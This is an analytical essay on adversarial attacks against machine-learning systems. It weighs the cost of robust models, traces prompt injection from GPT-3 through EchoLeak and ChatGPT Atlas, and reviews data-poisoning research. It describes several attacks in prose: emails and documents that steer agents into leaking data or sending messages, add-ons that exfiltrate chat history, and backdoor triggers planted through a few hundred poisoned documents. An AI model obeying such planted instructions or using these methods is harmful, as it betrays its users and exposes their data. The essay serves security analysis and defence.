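
Errors do not all cost the same, though. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a thief will have moved the money abroad. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes

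z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The robust model in the example needs to be only 86% accurate if k = 10, and only 47% accurate if k = 100. The second figure is so low because attacks, which make up 1% of inputs, could then do about as much damage as getting every ordinary input wrong. A company that does not know k cannot use the formula to justify its choice.

Some of the paper's supporting claims are weak. It says a robust model needs 100 to over 1,000 times the normal amount of computing, but the common ten-step method takes about eleven times as many passes through the network. It also says that robust models help most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but its formula implies the opposite, because a larger A allows a larger z.

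Raff and colleagues then rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker's knowledge for the average company. They conclude that only evasion by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model is realistic enough to call for a robust model. They argue that attackers with full knowledge usually have easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily alter the patient's record. Raff and colleagues put the chance of poisoning close to zero, partly because a company can check who labels its data and restore an older copy.

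These ratings come from the scenarios and "our judgment", not from counts of attacks. The poisoning rating does not fit Gmail, which faced at least four large attempts in a few months. The 2025 version adds that the ratings may not hold for a particular company.

The most persuasive part of the paper is its list of defenses that need not make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, although they take work and may annoy customers. A company can cryptographically sign each training example and its label to detect later changes, but this does not help if someone poisoned the example before the company labelled it. The company can also require a credit card or an access key to query a model, add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that an attack goes out of date before anyone can use it.

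### Eight reported attacks reconsidered

Raff and colleagues tested their argument on eight cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

| Case | Why they thought the risk limited | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus software | Researchers reported it and the company responded | A robust model, one of the few workable options |
| Clearview AI's exposed server | An ordinary security failure came first | A robust model as a second line of defence; original data kept offline |
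| Copied translation service | A thief would have to repeat the work for about 5,000 language pairs | None |
| Patterned sticker on a hat to defeat face recognition | The sticker draws attention to the wearer | Cropping, or a person who checks the picture |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Other parts of the filter still worked | None in particular |
| Shanghai tax office | Better ways to check identity already existed | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
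| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | Little effect on Google's market share | None |
| Sound that fools a voice check | It needs a known room and a set distance from the microphone | Accept only registered phones |

They thought six of the eight needed no robust model. They found robust models most useful when attackers had already stolen the model or data, or when the company had put the model on customers' computers, as antivirus firms do, where anyone could take it apart.

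The selection makes attacks look rarer than they are. Raff and colleagues left out catalogue cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the chatbot Tay, yet Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers use simple manual tricks. Including such cases would probably have strengthened the argument for cheap measures, since the paper's remedy for Tay is to have people review the incoming data and each updated model before release.

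The paper does recommend making robustness a priority for governments, which face other states with enormous resources; for banks, because a successful attack pays so well; and for commercially successful suppliers whose models other companies build on. It advises them to list the plausible attacks on each model, make the riskiest models robust and change the surrounding processes. It also predicts that the risk will grow, because if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. It therefore recommends including robustness at least in long-term plans.

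### Evasion of network intrusion detectors

Software that watches a network for intruders is a harder test of this argument because it certainly faces attackers. Even so, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026; first posted in 2023) concludes that the attacks in most research would be very hard to carry out.

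A model that detects network intrusions does not usually receive the traffic directly. Other software first turns the traffic into a list of measurements, such as packet length and duration. An outsider cannot edit these measurements. They can alter the packets, but they have to guess which measurements the model uses and change them in the right direction without breaking the connection or the attack. Many of the measurements also depend on each other, so an attacker cannot, for instance, make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Outsiders cannot see the detector's verdicts either, and an attacker with enough access to see them could simply use trial and error.

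Three published attacks came closest to being practical, but each had a drawback. The first padded packets with random bytes, which can make malicious traffic easier to detect. The second inferred the detector's reactions from response times and processor load, which requires the attacker to stay inside the network for a long time. The third trained a copy of the detector, but assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy still believe that such attacks could be "lethal".

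The researchers also tested attacks by someone who knew everything about the model. They built three detectors, attacked them using that knowledge, and retrained them daily on ordinary data. At first, the attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of all three. After a day's retraining, attacks based on the old information left all three more than 90% accurate. This is encouraging for companies that retrain anyway, but the test used only three days of data from 2018 and a system the researchers had built. Retraining was less effective for Google's file sorter, where an attack developed on another copy still succeeded 35% of the time.

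In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers compared about 2,200 configurations. Large changes to the input fooled a small network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs less than 30% of the time. They fooled much deeper networks more than half the time, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute the small network's resistance partly to derivatives of zero, which hide the gradient from the attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around other defences that hid the gradient, so a company that relied on a simpler model might still be vulnerable. A better reason to give evasion a low priority is that the detector is hard to reach from outside.

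### What would a defence have to prevent to pay for itself?

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the likelihood of attack. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $2 million. A defence would halve the chance of one, but the lost accuracy would cost $100,000 a year. If P is the yearly chance of a successful attack without the defence, the expected saving is

0.5 × P × $2 million = P × $1 million

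The defence therefore pays only if P is above 10%.

| Yearly chance of a successful attack | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | −$90,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $200,000 | +$100,000 |

Nobody had measured the probability of an attack. The practitioners who told Grosse and colleagues that their risk was low could have meant a 3% chance or a 15% chance, and those lead to opposite decisions about whether to invest in defenses.

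In general, the threshold is the yearly cost of the defence divided by the product of the loss and the share of attacks the defence prevents. If the loss were $20 million, the threshold would fall to 1%. If attackers adapted and the defence stopped only a tenth of attacks, it would rise to 50%. If the company could halve the risk for $5,000 a year, perhaps by limiting how much training data any one user can supply, the threshold would be only 0.5%. A company could therefore be right to reject a robust model but wrong to do nothing else, on the same estimate of the risk.

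### Companies that could not count attacks

Critics of the companies can fairly argue that few attacks were recorded because hardly anyone was looking for them. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a deployed model for attacks. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being successfully attacked each year but would notice only one successful attack in four. It would record an attack in about 5% of years and, judging by that rate, reject a defence that would have saved it $100,000 a year after costs.

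Even with perfect monitoring, a single company would struggle to judge its risk from its own record. If the chance of a successful attack were 20% each year, about a third of companies would still go five years without one. A company would need 29 years without a successful attack to be 95% confident that its yearly chance was below 10%. Twenty-nine similar companies could learn as much in one year by pooling their records, provided they kept them.

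The share of inputs that are attacks is easier to measure. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company have experts check a random sample of its model's predictions, whether or not it worries about attackers. If they check n predictions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that

p < 3 / n

So 300 checks would put p below 1%. For a company whose errors all cost about the same, that would justify rejecting a robust model that was more than one percentage point less accurate. The checkers have to be able to recognise an attack, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss a backdoor that someone uses once a year. For common attacks, though, companies could have measured p fairly cheaply instead of guessing it.

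### Losses to other people and the cost of waiting

The example assumed that the company would bear the whole $2 million loss. If it bore only $500,000 and its users bore the rest, its threshold would rise from 10% to 40%. At a yearly chance of 20%, it would sensibly refuse the defence, even though the company and its users together would be better off with it. When a phishing page gets past a filter, for example, the filter's maker may eventually lose a customer, but the person who typed in a password loses money immediately. The formulas in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* include only the company's own losses, so low spending can be a correct business decision under them and still leave the public poorly protected.

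Waiting also costs money, because defences take time to build. Suppose the yearly chance jumps from 5% to 20% and the defence takes two years to build. A company that starts only after the jump misses out on $200,000 in expected net savings, as much as it would lose by running the defence four years too early. This is a good reason to keep logs, control access to training data and hire someone who understands the attacks. It did little to justify buying a robust image model in 2018, when most new defences soon failed.

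### The falling cost of attack

Low estimates of the risk also depended on attacks taking a lot of work, and AI systems can now do part of it. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an AI agent the paper and code for a published defence and asks it to produce images that defeat the defence. The test contains 51 real implementations and 24 simplified ones from a course. In the preprint of March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version, published that July, several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are best read as a minimum.

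AI agents have also begun to improve the attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised methods that succeeded every time against a specially hardened language model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. However, the agents mostly recombined known ideas, and their methods use the model's internals. Defenders can automate the search for weaknesses too. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI to do this for coding agents in *Agent Hacks Agents*, and fixes based on the findings cut the success rate of attacks by 41 percentage points in one set of tests.

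Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that a researcher spent about $1,500 and three months training an open model whose output got past Microsoft's widely used security product about 8% of the time. Few criminals would find $1,500 an obstacle. Three months of a specialist's time costs far more, but the model has to be trained only once.

Attacks that take little effort matter because attackers can repeat them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, which has since been superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so repetition helps attackers less than that calculation suggests. It still helps them a great deal, so a limit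 on attempts is worthwhile.

Evidence from criminals' actual attacks is less dramatic. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that only 12 of 405 malware samples linked to AI reached computers in real use. The count comes from Palo Alto Networks, whose own report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), says that existing detection methods stop such code before it runs. The company sells detection products, and its count cannot include malware that nobody found. Attackers are also adapting to AI defences. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes techniques that malware authors are developing to defeat automated analysis by AI.

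As attacks get cheaper, attackers can profit from targets that were once too small to be worth attacking. A company that correctly ignored evasion in 2020 may therefore be wrong to ignore it now, even if its system has not changed.

### Sound decisions and lucky ones

A company's decision to do nothing was sound if it followed from checked facts about its own system, but if nobody had checked and no attack came, the company was lucky. Whether an attack came doesn't show whether the decision was sound. In the example, refusing the defence is a mistake when the yearly chance of an attack is 20%, yet a third of the companies that refused it would not have been attacked after five years. When the chance is 5%, refusing is correct, but 23% of the companies that refused would have been attacked by then.

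The practitioner whose organisation trained only on its own clinical studies had a sound reason to dismiss poisoning. The Sophos team also had a sound reason to rank the published attacks below the ones it dealt with every day. The company that let the public upload pictures was relying on luck unless it had some way to notice abuse, and the bank manager who left the matter to the security team was probably relying on luck too.

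Which side is right depends mostly on who can reach the model and who pays when it fails:

| System | Whose case holds |
|---|---|
| Internal forecasts and models trained on closed data | The companies': few outsiders can reach the inputs or gain from errors |
| Network intrusion detection | The companies', as far as gradient-based evasion is concerned |
| Hospitals | The companies', for now: criminals earn more from ransomware |
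| Services that learn from or judge the public's content | Divided: robust models were rarely worth the price, but limits on users and checks before release were |
| Spam and fraud detection | The critics' on the need for defences, though these need not be robust models |
| Antivirus software on customers' computers | The critics', including on robust models, because attackers can study the product at home |
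| Banks and government identity checks | The critics': a single success can pay well, and the victims may be members of the public |
| Suppliers of models to other companies | The critics': one weakness can affect every customer |

The critics argue that banks and governments should take the threat seriously, but this does not always require a robust model. A robust model would have been little use against the identity frauds in Shanghai and California.

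## Did the same delay happen again with language models?

Companies that kept outsiders away from their models had a good reason to ignore evasion attacks. Many lost that reason when they connected language models to email and the web, because a model has to read a stranger's message to summarise it. If the message contains a prompt injection, the model may follow the stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

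### The warnings of 2022

Developers built early products on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 by joining two pieces of text. A translation service, for example, put its own instruction in front of whatever the customer typed and sent both to the model as one block. If I is the developer's instruction and D is the outside text, the model receives the combined string I + D and calculates

P(next word | I + D)

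This calculation does not separate the instruction (I) from the data (D). A customer who typed a new instruction instead of a sentence to translate could therefore get GPT-3 to follow it instead of translating.

The company Preamble privately warned OpenAI about prompt injection before the public knew of it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) also dates the first report to that May. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't show that anyone there understood the problem.

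The public warning came that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. The software developer Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September, 132 days after Preamble's email. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Three days later a recruitment start-up, Remoteli.io, released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users quickly made it repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and threaten the president. The AI Incident Database lists the hijacking as *Incident 352*.

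Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing technology. Goodside suggested putting the outside text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but another user found a way around it. Other people suggested having a second AI check for attacks, but someone wrote a message that got past the checker too. On 16 September, Willison (2022) warned developers in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that there was no reliable defence, whereas image researchers had taken years to learn that most of their defences were unreliable.

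### From a Twitter bot to office email

The Twitter bot could do little damage because it could only post. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the system can see private information, reads text the attacker wrote, and can send information out. Many early products did not meet at least one of these conditions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. This embarrassed Microsoft but exposed no customer's files.

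A much more serious flaw turned up in 2023 in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that a component meant for mathematics let an attacker run any code on the computer. But LangChain was a tool for developers, and few office workers would have used it directly.

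EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker needed to send only one email. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering an employee's question, it could pass private information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals exploited it.

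Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim did not have to do anything. But LangChain had a serious prompt-injection flaw about two years earlier, and Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft knew about the threat and had built two defences against it, yet one email could still turn the product it shipped against its user. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past a classifier built to catch prompt injection and a filter that removed suspicious links.

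Companies then gave the models more to do. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a malicious add-on could make an assistant send someone's WhatsApp history to a stranger. Asking the user for permission was little help, because the add-on misused a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved (SmarterArticles, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, 2026). That October, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can click, type and use websites where the user is logged in. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer Atlas, and that Brave, a rival browser company, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable.

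These dates give the following gaps, counted from the day Willison named the attack:

| Date | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Preamble warns OpenAI privately | 4 months before |
| September 2022 | Users hijack the Remoteli.io bot | 3 days |
| 2023 | LangChain flaw | 4 to 15 months |
| March 2024 | Microsoft researchers publish ways to mark outside text as data | 18 months |
| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports EchoLeak | 28 months |
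| March 2025 | Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich publish a design that limits what a hijacked model can do | 30 months |
| October 2025 | OpenAI releases Atlas | 37 months |
| December 2025 | OpenAI announces that it has retrained Atlas's agent against newly found attacks | 39 months |

Vendors reacted to attacks on language models within a few years, whereas fourteen years passed between Lowd and Meek's spam tests and Microsoft's monotonic models. But the products also spread faster. Office workers had been using Copilot on their own email for some time before the Google and ETH Zurich design appeared.

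### What vendors tried

The simplest defence is to mark text that comes from outside. A developer can put a stranger's email between special labels, or alter it in a consistent way, and tell the model to treat the marked text as data. Vendors also train models to give the user's instructions priority over any in a document. Both methods make attacks harder, but they rely on the model to ignore the attacker's instructions, which it can fail to do.

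OpenAI defends its Atlas browser agent with a form of adversarial training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that writes a malicious text and sends it to a simulator. The simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and the attacker revises the text and tries again. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that succeed. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore those attacks and repeats the process.

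In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's attacker can steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In a later test against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Human testers alone would therefore have missed most of the weaknesses.

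A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit what it can then do. Willison outlined a version in April 2023 that used two models, nearly two years before the Google and ETH Zurich paper. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, recommends a simple rule: when a model reads text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. If U is the set of actions the user may take and S₁, S₂ and so on are the actions open to each person whose text the model has read, then

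allowed actions = U ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ …

An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could summarise it but not open the user's files or send messages, because the stranger isn't allowed to do either. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so no wording in the email can override it. But the rule would also block the assistant when the user may want it to find a file and send it to that stranger. A vendor that applied the rule strictly would have to give up many of the uses it advertises for its agent, which probably explains why vendors have put so much work into training.

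Some published defences for language models failed in the same way as earlier ones for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported success rates near zero. Some of the same researchers had broken the image-classifier defences.

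### How often do attacks still succeed?

By 2026 the leading companies were publishing measured rates, which vary enormously with the test.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's own indirect attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% |
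| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The same | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 8.5% |

The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported by VentureBeat. A buyer cannot judge a model by a single rate, because the same model resisted every attack in one setting but failed against more than half in another. VentureBeat also says that for years nobody measured the risk. That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI's earlier reports included prompt-injection tests. OpenAI later dropped the tests because its models had become too good at them.

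The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra OpenAI's most robust model yet against prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, the attack success rate fell 18-fold from Sol to Astra, but in a test by Gray Swan, an outside company, it fell only about threefold. The comparison is rough because the two tests measure different things. Still, OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and tested it with the same family of attackers, which may have made the internal result look better. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from contests held before either model was released, so an attacker who practised on Astra itself might exceed the 8.5% success rate in that test.

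Even a 0.21% success rate matters to an attacker who can send the same message to many people. If the attacker emailed 10,000 assistants, about 21 attempts would succeed at that rate, and about 377 at Sol's. Spammers have long profited from lower success rates, although OpenAI's attacks are probably far better than an ordinary criminal's.

Anthropic's models have improved as well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test. That month Willison (2026) described an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to make it leak a secret by email. By the rule given earlier, p < 3/n, 6,000 failed attempts would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for similar attempts. The same model did far worse when it had to operate a computer through its screen. Willison agrees that training has made attacks much harder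 but still advises against any system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in different words, so the number of attacks a company has found is a poor measure of how many kinds it can resist.

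Tests of finished products look worse than the companies' figures for their newest models. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents already in use, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. That figure calls for some caution because it comes from one review reported by a minor news site. If it is even roughly right, many companies were using older models or giving their agents too much access.

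Neither OpenAI nor the NCSC expects a complete solution. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. The NCSC's David C thinks programmers may never be able to stop it the way they stopped SQL injection, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The NCSC advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Google's researchers took a similar view in their 2025 design, which limits the damage from attacks instead of relying on the model to recognise every one.

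Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools to attack AI agents. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, approaching 1% of all the prompts it saw. Some of those detections must be false alarms or researchers' tests, and Check Point sells protection, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. Still, the figure gives a rough idea of the share of inputs that are hostile, which hardly anyone had in 2020.

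### Poisoned training data

Language models also made poisoning more plausible. Many companies had dismissed it because outsiders could not access their training data, but developers of large models collect much of their data from the public web.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some large image collections were lists of web addresses. Users had to download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the list's makers had checked them. By then some of the domain names had expired, and a stranger could buy them and put up something else. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures.

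They also described an attack on collections that copy Wikipedia at scheduled times. Wikipedia's editors usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but if someone makes the edit just before the scheduled copy, the copy will include it. The team warned the collections' maintainers and suggested cheap defences. For example, a maintainer can publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that anyone who downloads the picture later can tell whether it has changed. This check misses pictures that were malicious from the start, and it also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as photographs a website has resized.

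The study left open how much poisoned data it would take to attack a large language model. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document trained the model to produce gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase, which makes this a backdoor attack.

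One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. The models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in all. For a model with N parameters, the poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / (20 × N) = 21,000 / N

This comes to 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share at every size, attacking the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. The SpamBayes attack used 1%, but it aimed to spoil the whole filter.

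A person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but the result does not show that poisoning a commercial model would be that easy. The largest model in the study was small by commercial standards, and the pattern may not hold for much bigger ones. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also easy and fairly harmless, while making it write subtly insecure code might take many more documents. An attacker would have to get the pages into the training data and past the company's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the further training companies do before release. In smaller experiments, the team found the same pattern when it poisoned the data for this later stage.

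The real cases Smith and Ingram describe are cruder. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The files exploited a weakness in a common storage format to run harmful code when someone opened them, so the attackers did not need to poison any training data. Malicious models using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. Without any new research, users could have checked signatures and opened unfamiliar models on an isolated machine. Their failure to use available defenses is much closer to the old pattern than anything the large vendors did about prompt injection.

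Attackers may also have less need to poison training data now. Check Point reports that attackers plant malicious configuration files, which an agent loads and trusts every time it starts. One of the four attacks in July 2026 planted false information in an agent's memory. Either method can make an agent misbehave for a long time, as a backdoor does, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to train its next model.

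### Vendors that knew and buyers that may not have

Ignorance explains little of what the large vendors did, since OpenAI had a private warning in May 2022 and Microsoft had a classifier for prompt injection before Aim Labs found EchoLeak. The release of OpenAI's Atlas is the clearest case. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch announcement gave little detail about the problem. Within days, Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, addressed prompt injection by name. According to an October report in Fortune (2025), he described safeguards that included a mode in which the agent works without the user's passwords and another that asks the user to watch it on sensitive sites. Two months later, OpenAI said the agent had widened the "security threat surface" and advised people not to give it broad orders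 such as dealing with all their email.

OpenAI had therefore decided that the risk was acceptable, and there is a fair argument for that decision. If nobody can solve prompt injection completely, a company that waits for a complete solution will never release an agent, and people use email despite scams. Releasing a product also exposes it to attacks that the company's own testers might not think of. OpenAI kept looking for weaknesses after the launch and fixed some before it knew of any criminal using them.

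The argument is weaker when applied to how much access the agent gets. OpenAI could have released Atlas with only the logged-out mode, or prevented the agent from sending anything after reading a stranger's text. It chose to offer broader access and ask users to be careful. If an agent forwards someone's tax documents, most of the loss falls on that person, not OpenAI. Only OpenAI knows how the agent performs in the company's private tests.

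How well buyers understand prompt injection is harder to establish, because none of the surveys discussed earlier measured it. The best evidence is the impression of one expert, David C, who writes that even experienced web developers do not understand it well and that many security professionals think it is another form of SQL injection. VentureBeat likewise says that security teams treated it as theoretical.

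These people have at least heard of prompt injection, whereas many practitioners in 2020 had not heard of poisoning or evasion. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first among those for language models, and many courses for developers now cover it. An earlier NCSC warning compared it to SQL injection (ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*). The comparison made the danger easy to grasp, but it may also have encouraged the mistake that David C complains about, because SQL injection has a dependable fix.

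A buyer who makes that mistake will expect the supplier to have fixed the problem, as many security analysts did with machine-learning libraries in 2020. They may connect an agent to the payroll system and trust a filter to stop every attack. Published attack success rates should make this less likely, but they are hard to use. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose and found that they test different things. Meta, for instance, reports that its filters cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public set of 97 tasks, but this measures the filters, not the agent a company would deploy. A company still has to test its own agent to find out how often it would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

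## What have companies and governments changed, and which changes help?

A company that wants to test how well its model withstands attacks can now look up known techniques in a public catalogue and hire people who have broken AI systems before. In 2018 the catalogue did not exist and hardly anyone did that job. Companies have made many changes like these since then, but for most of them nobody has measured whether attacks have become rarer or less harmful as a result.

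| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Microsoft sets up an AI red team; Facebook holds a contest to break its own AI systems |
| February 2019 | The research firm Gartner publishes its first report on adversarial machine learning |
| October 2020 | Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations release the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix |
| June 2021 | The matrix gets its own website under a new name, ATLAS |
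| 2023 | Google sets up a separate AI red team |
| 2025 | NIST publishes a new edition of its taxonomy; ATLAS adds ways of attacking AI agents |
| October 2026 | MITRE adds prompt injection to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems |
| November 2026 | NIST drafts another edition, about agents |

### What prompted these steps

In its first report, Gartner told managers to prepare for corrupted data, stolen models and adversarial examples, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues. That October, Gartner predicted that through 2022, 30% of "AI cyberattacks" would use one of these methods. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quotes the prediction as a reason to act. Eidson's article on MITRE's website, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, misstates it as 30% of all cyberattacks, which would be far more. Nobody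 could check either version because hardly anyone was counting attacks on AI.

Microsoft had two reasons for the matrix. It said it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over four years, though it gave no figures, and it had interviewed security analysts who thought the threat was futuristic. Charles Clancy of MITRE also supported the matrix but was less alarmed. In an interview that MITRE published about the project, he said that the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid were squirrels and that people often overstated the risks of AI.

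Microsoft and MITRE laid out their catalogue like ATT&CK, so that analysts would not have to learn a new system, and filled it with techniques they had checked against working products. Eidson reports that MITRE renamed it ATLAS to get more people to use it. At the launch of ATLAS, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and by July 2026 there were 68 case studies.

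In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit more than 20 of the new case studies to a project that MITRE began with member companies in 2024. Five of the 16 contributors they name are banks, which have more to fear from these attacks than most companies. MITRE has also made cases easier to submit and now publishes monthly, so the catalogue would probably have grown even if attacks had not become more common.

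Outside that circle, ATLAS is still fairly unfamiliar. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the technology consultancy Thoughtworks rates it "Assess", meaning worth exploring but not yet worth adopting by default. Thoughtworks has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

It is unclear which company had the first AI red team. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook. But *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which Siva Kumar co-wrote, dates Microsoft's team to 2018. Microsoft's team grew out of its existing red teams and at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks. Google's team came five years after Microsoft's, during the rush to release generative AI.

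### Looking at the whole system

After studying what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues proposed that researchers write threat models for whole systems. For example, a spammer wants to sell pills, and fooling the model is only one step towards that. A threat model should therefore define the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities in relation to the whole product, including the parts that don't use machine learning.

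Microsoft's red team starts from the harm an attack could do and works backwards, because the same language model is far more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. The team also considers what the model can do. For example, a small model may not understand instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing it with them would waste time.

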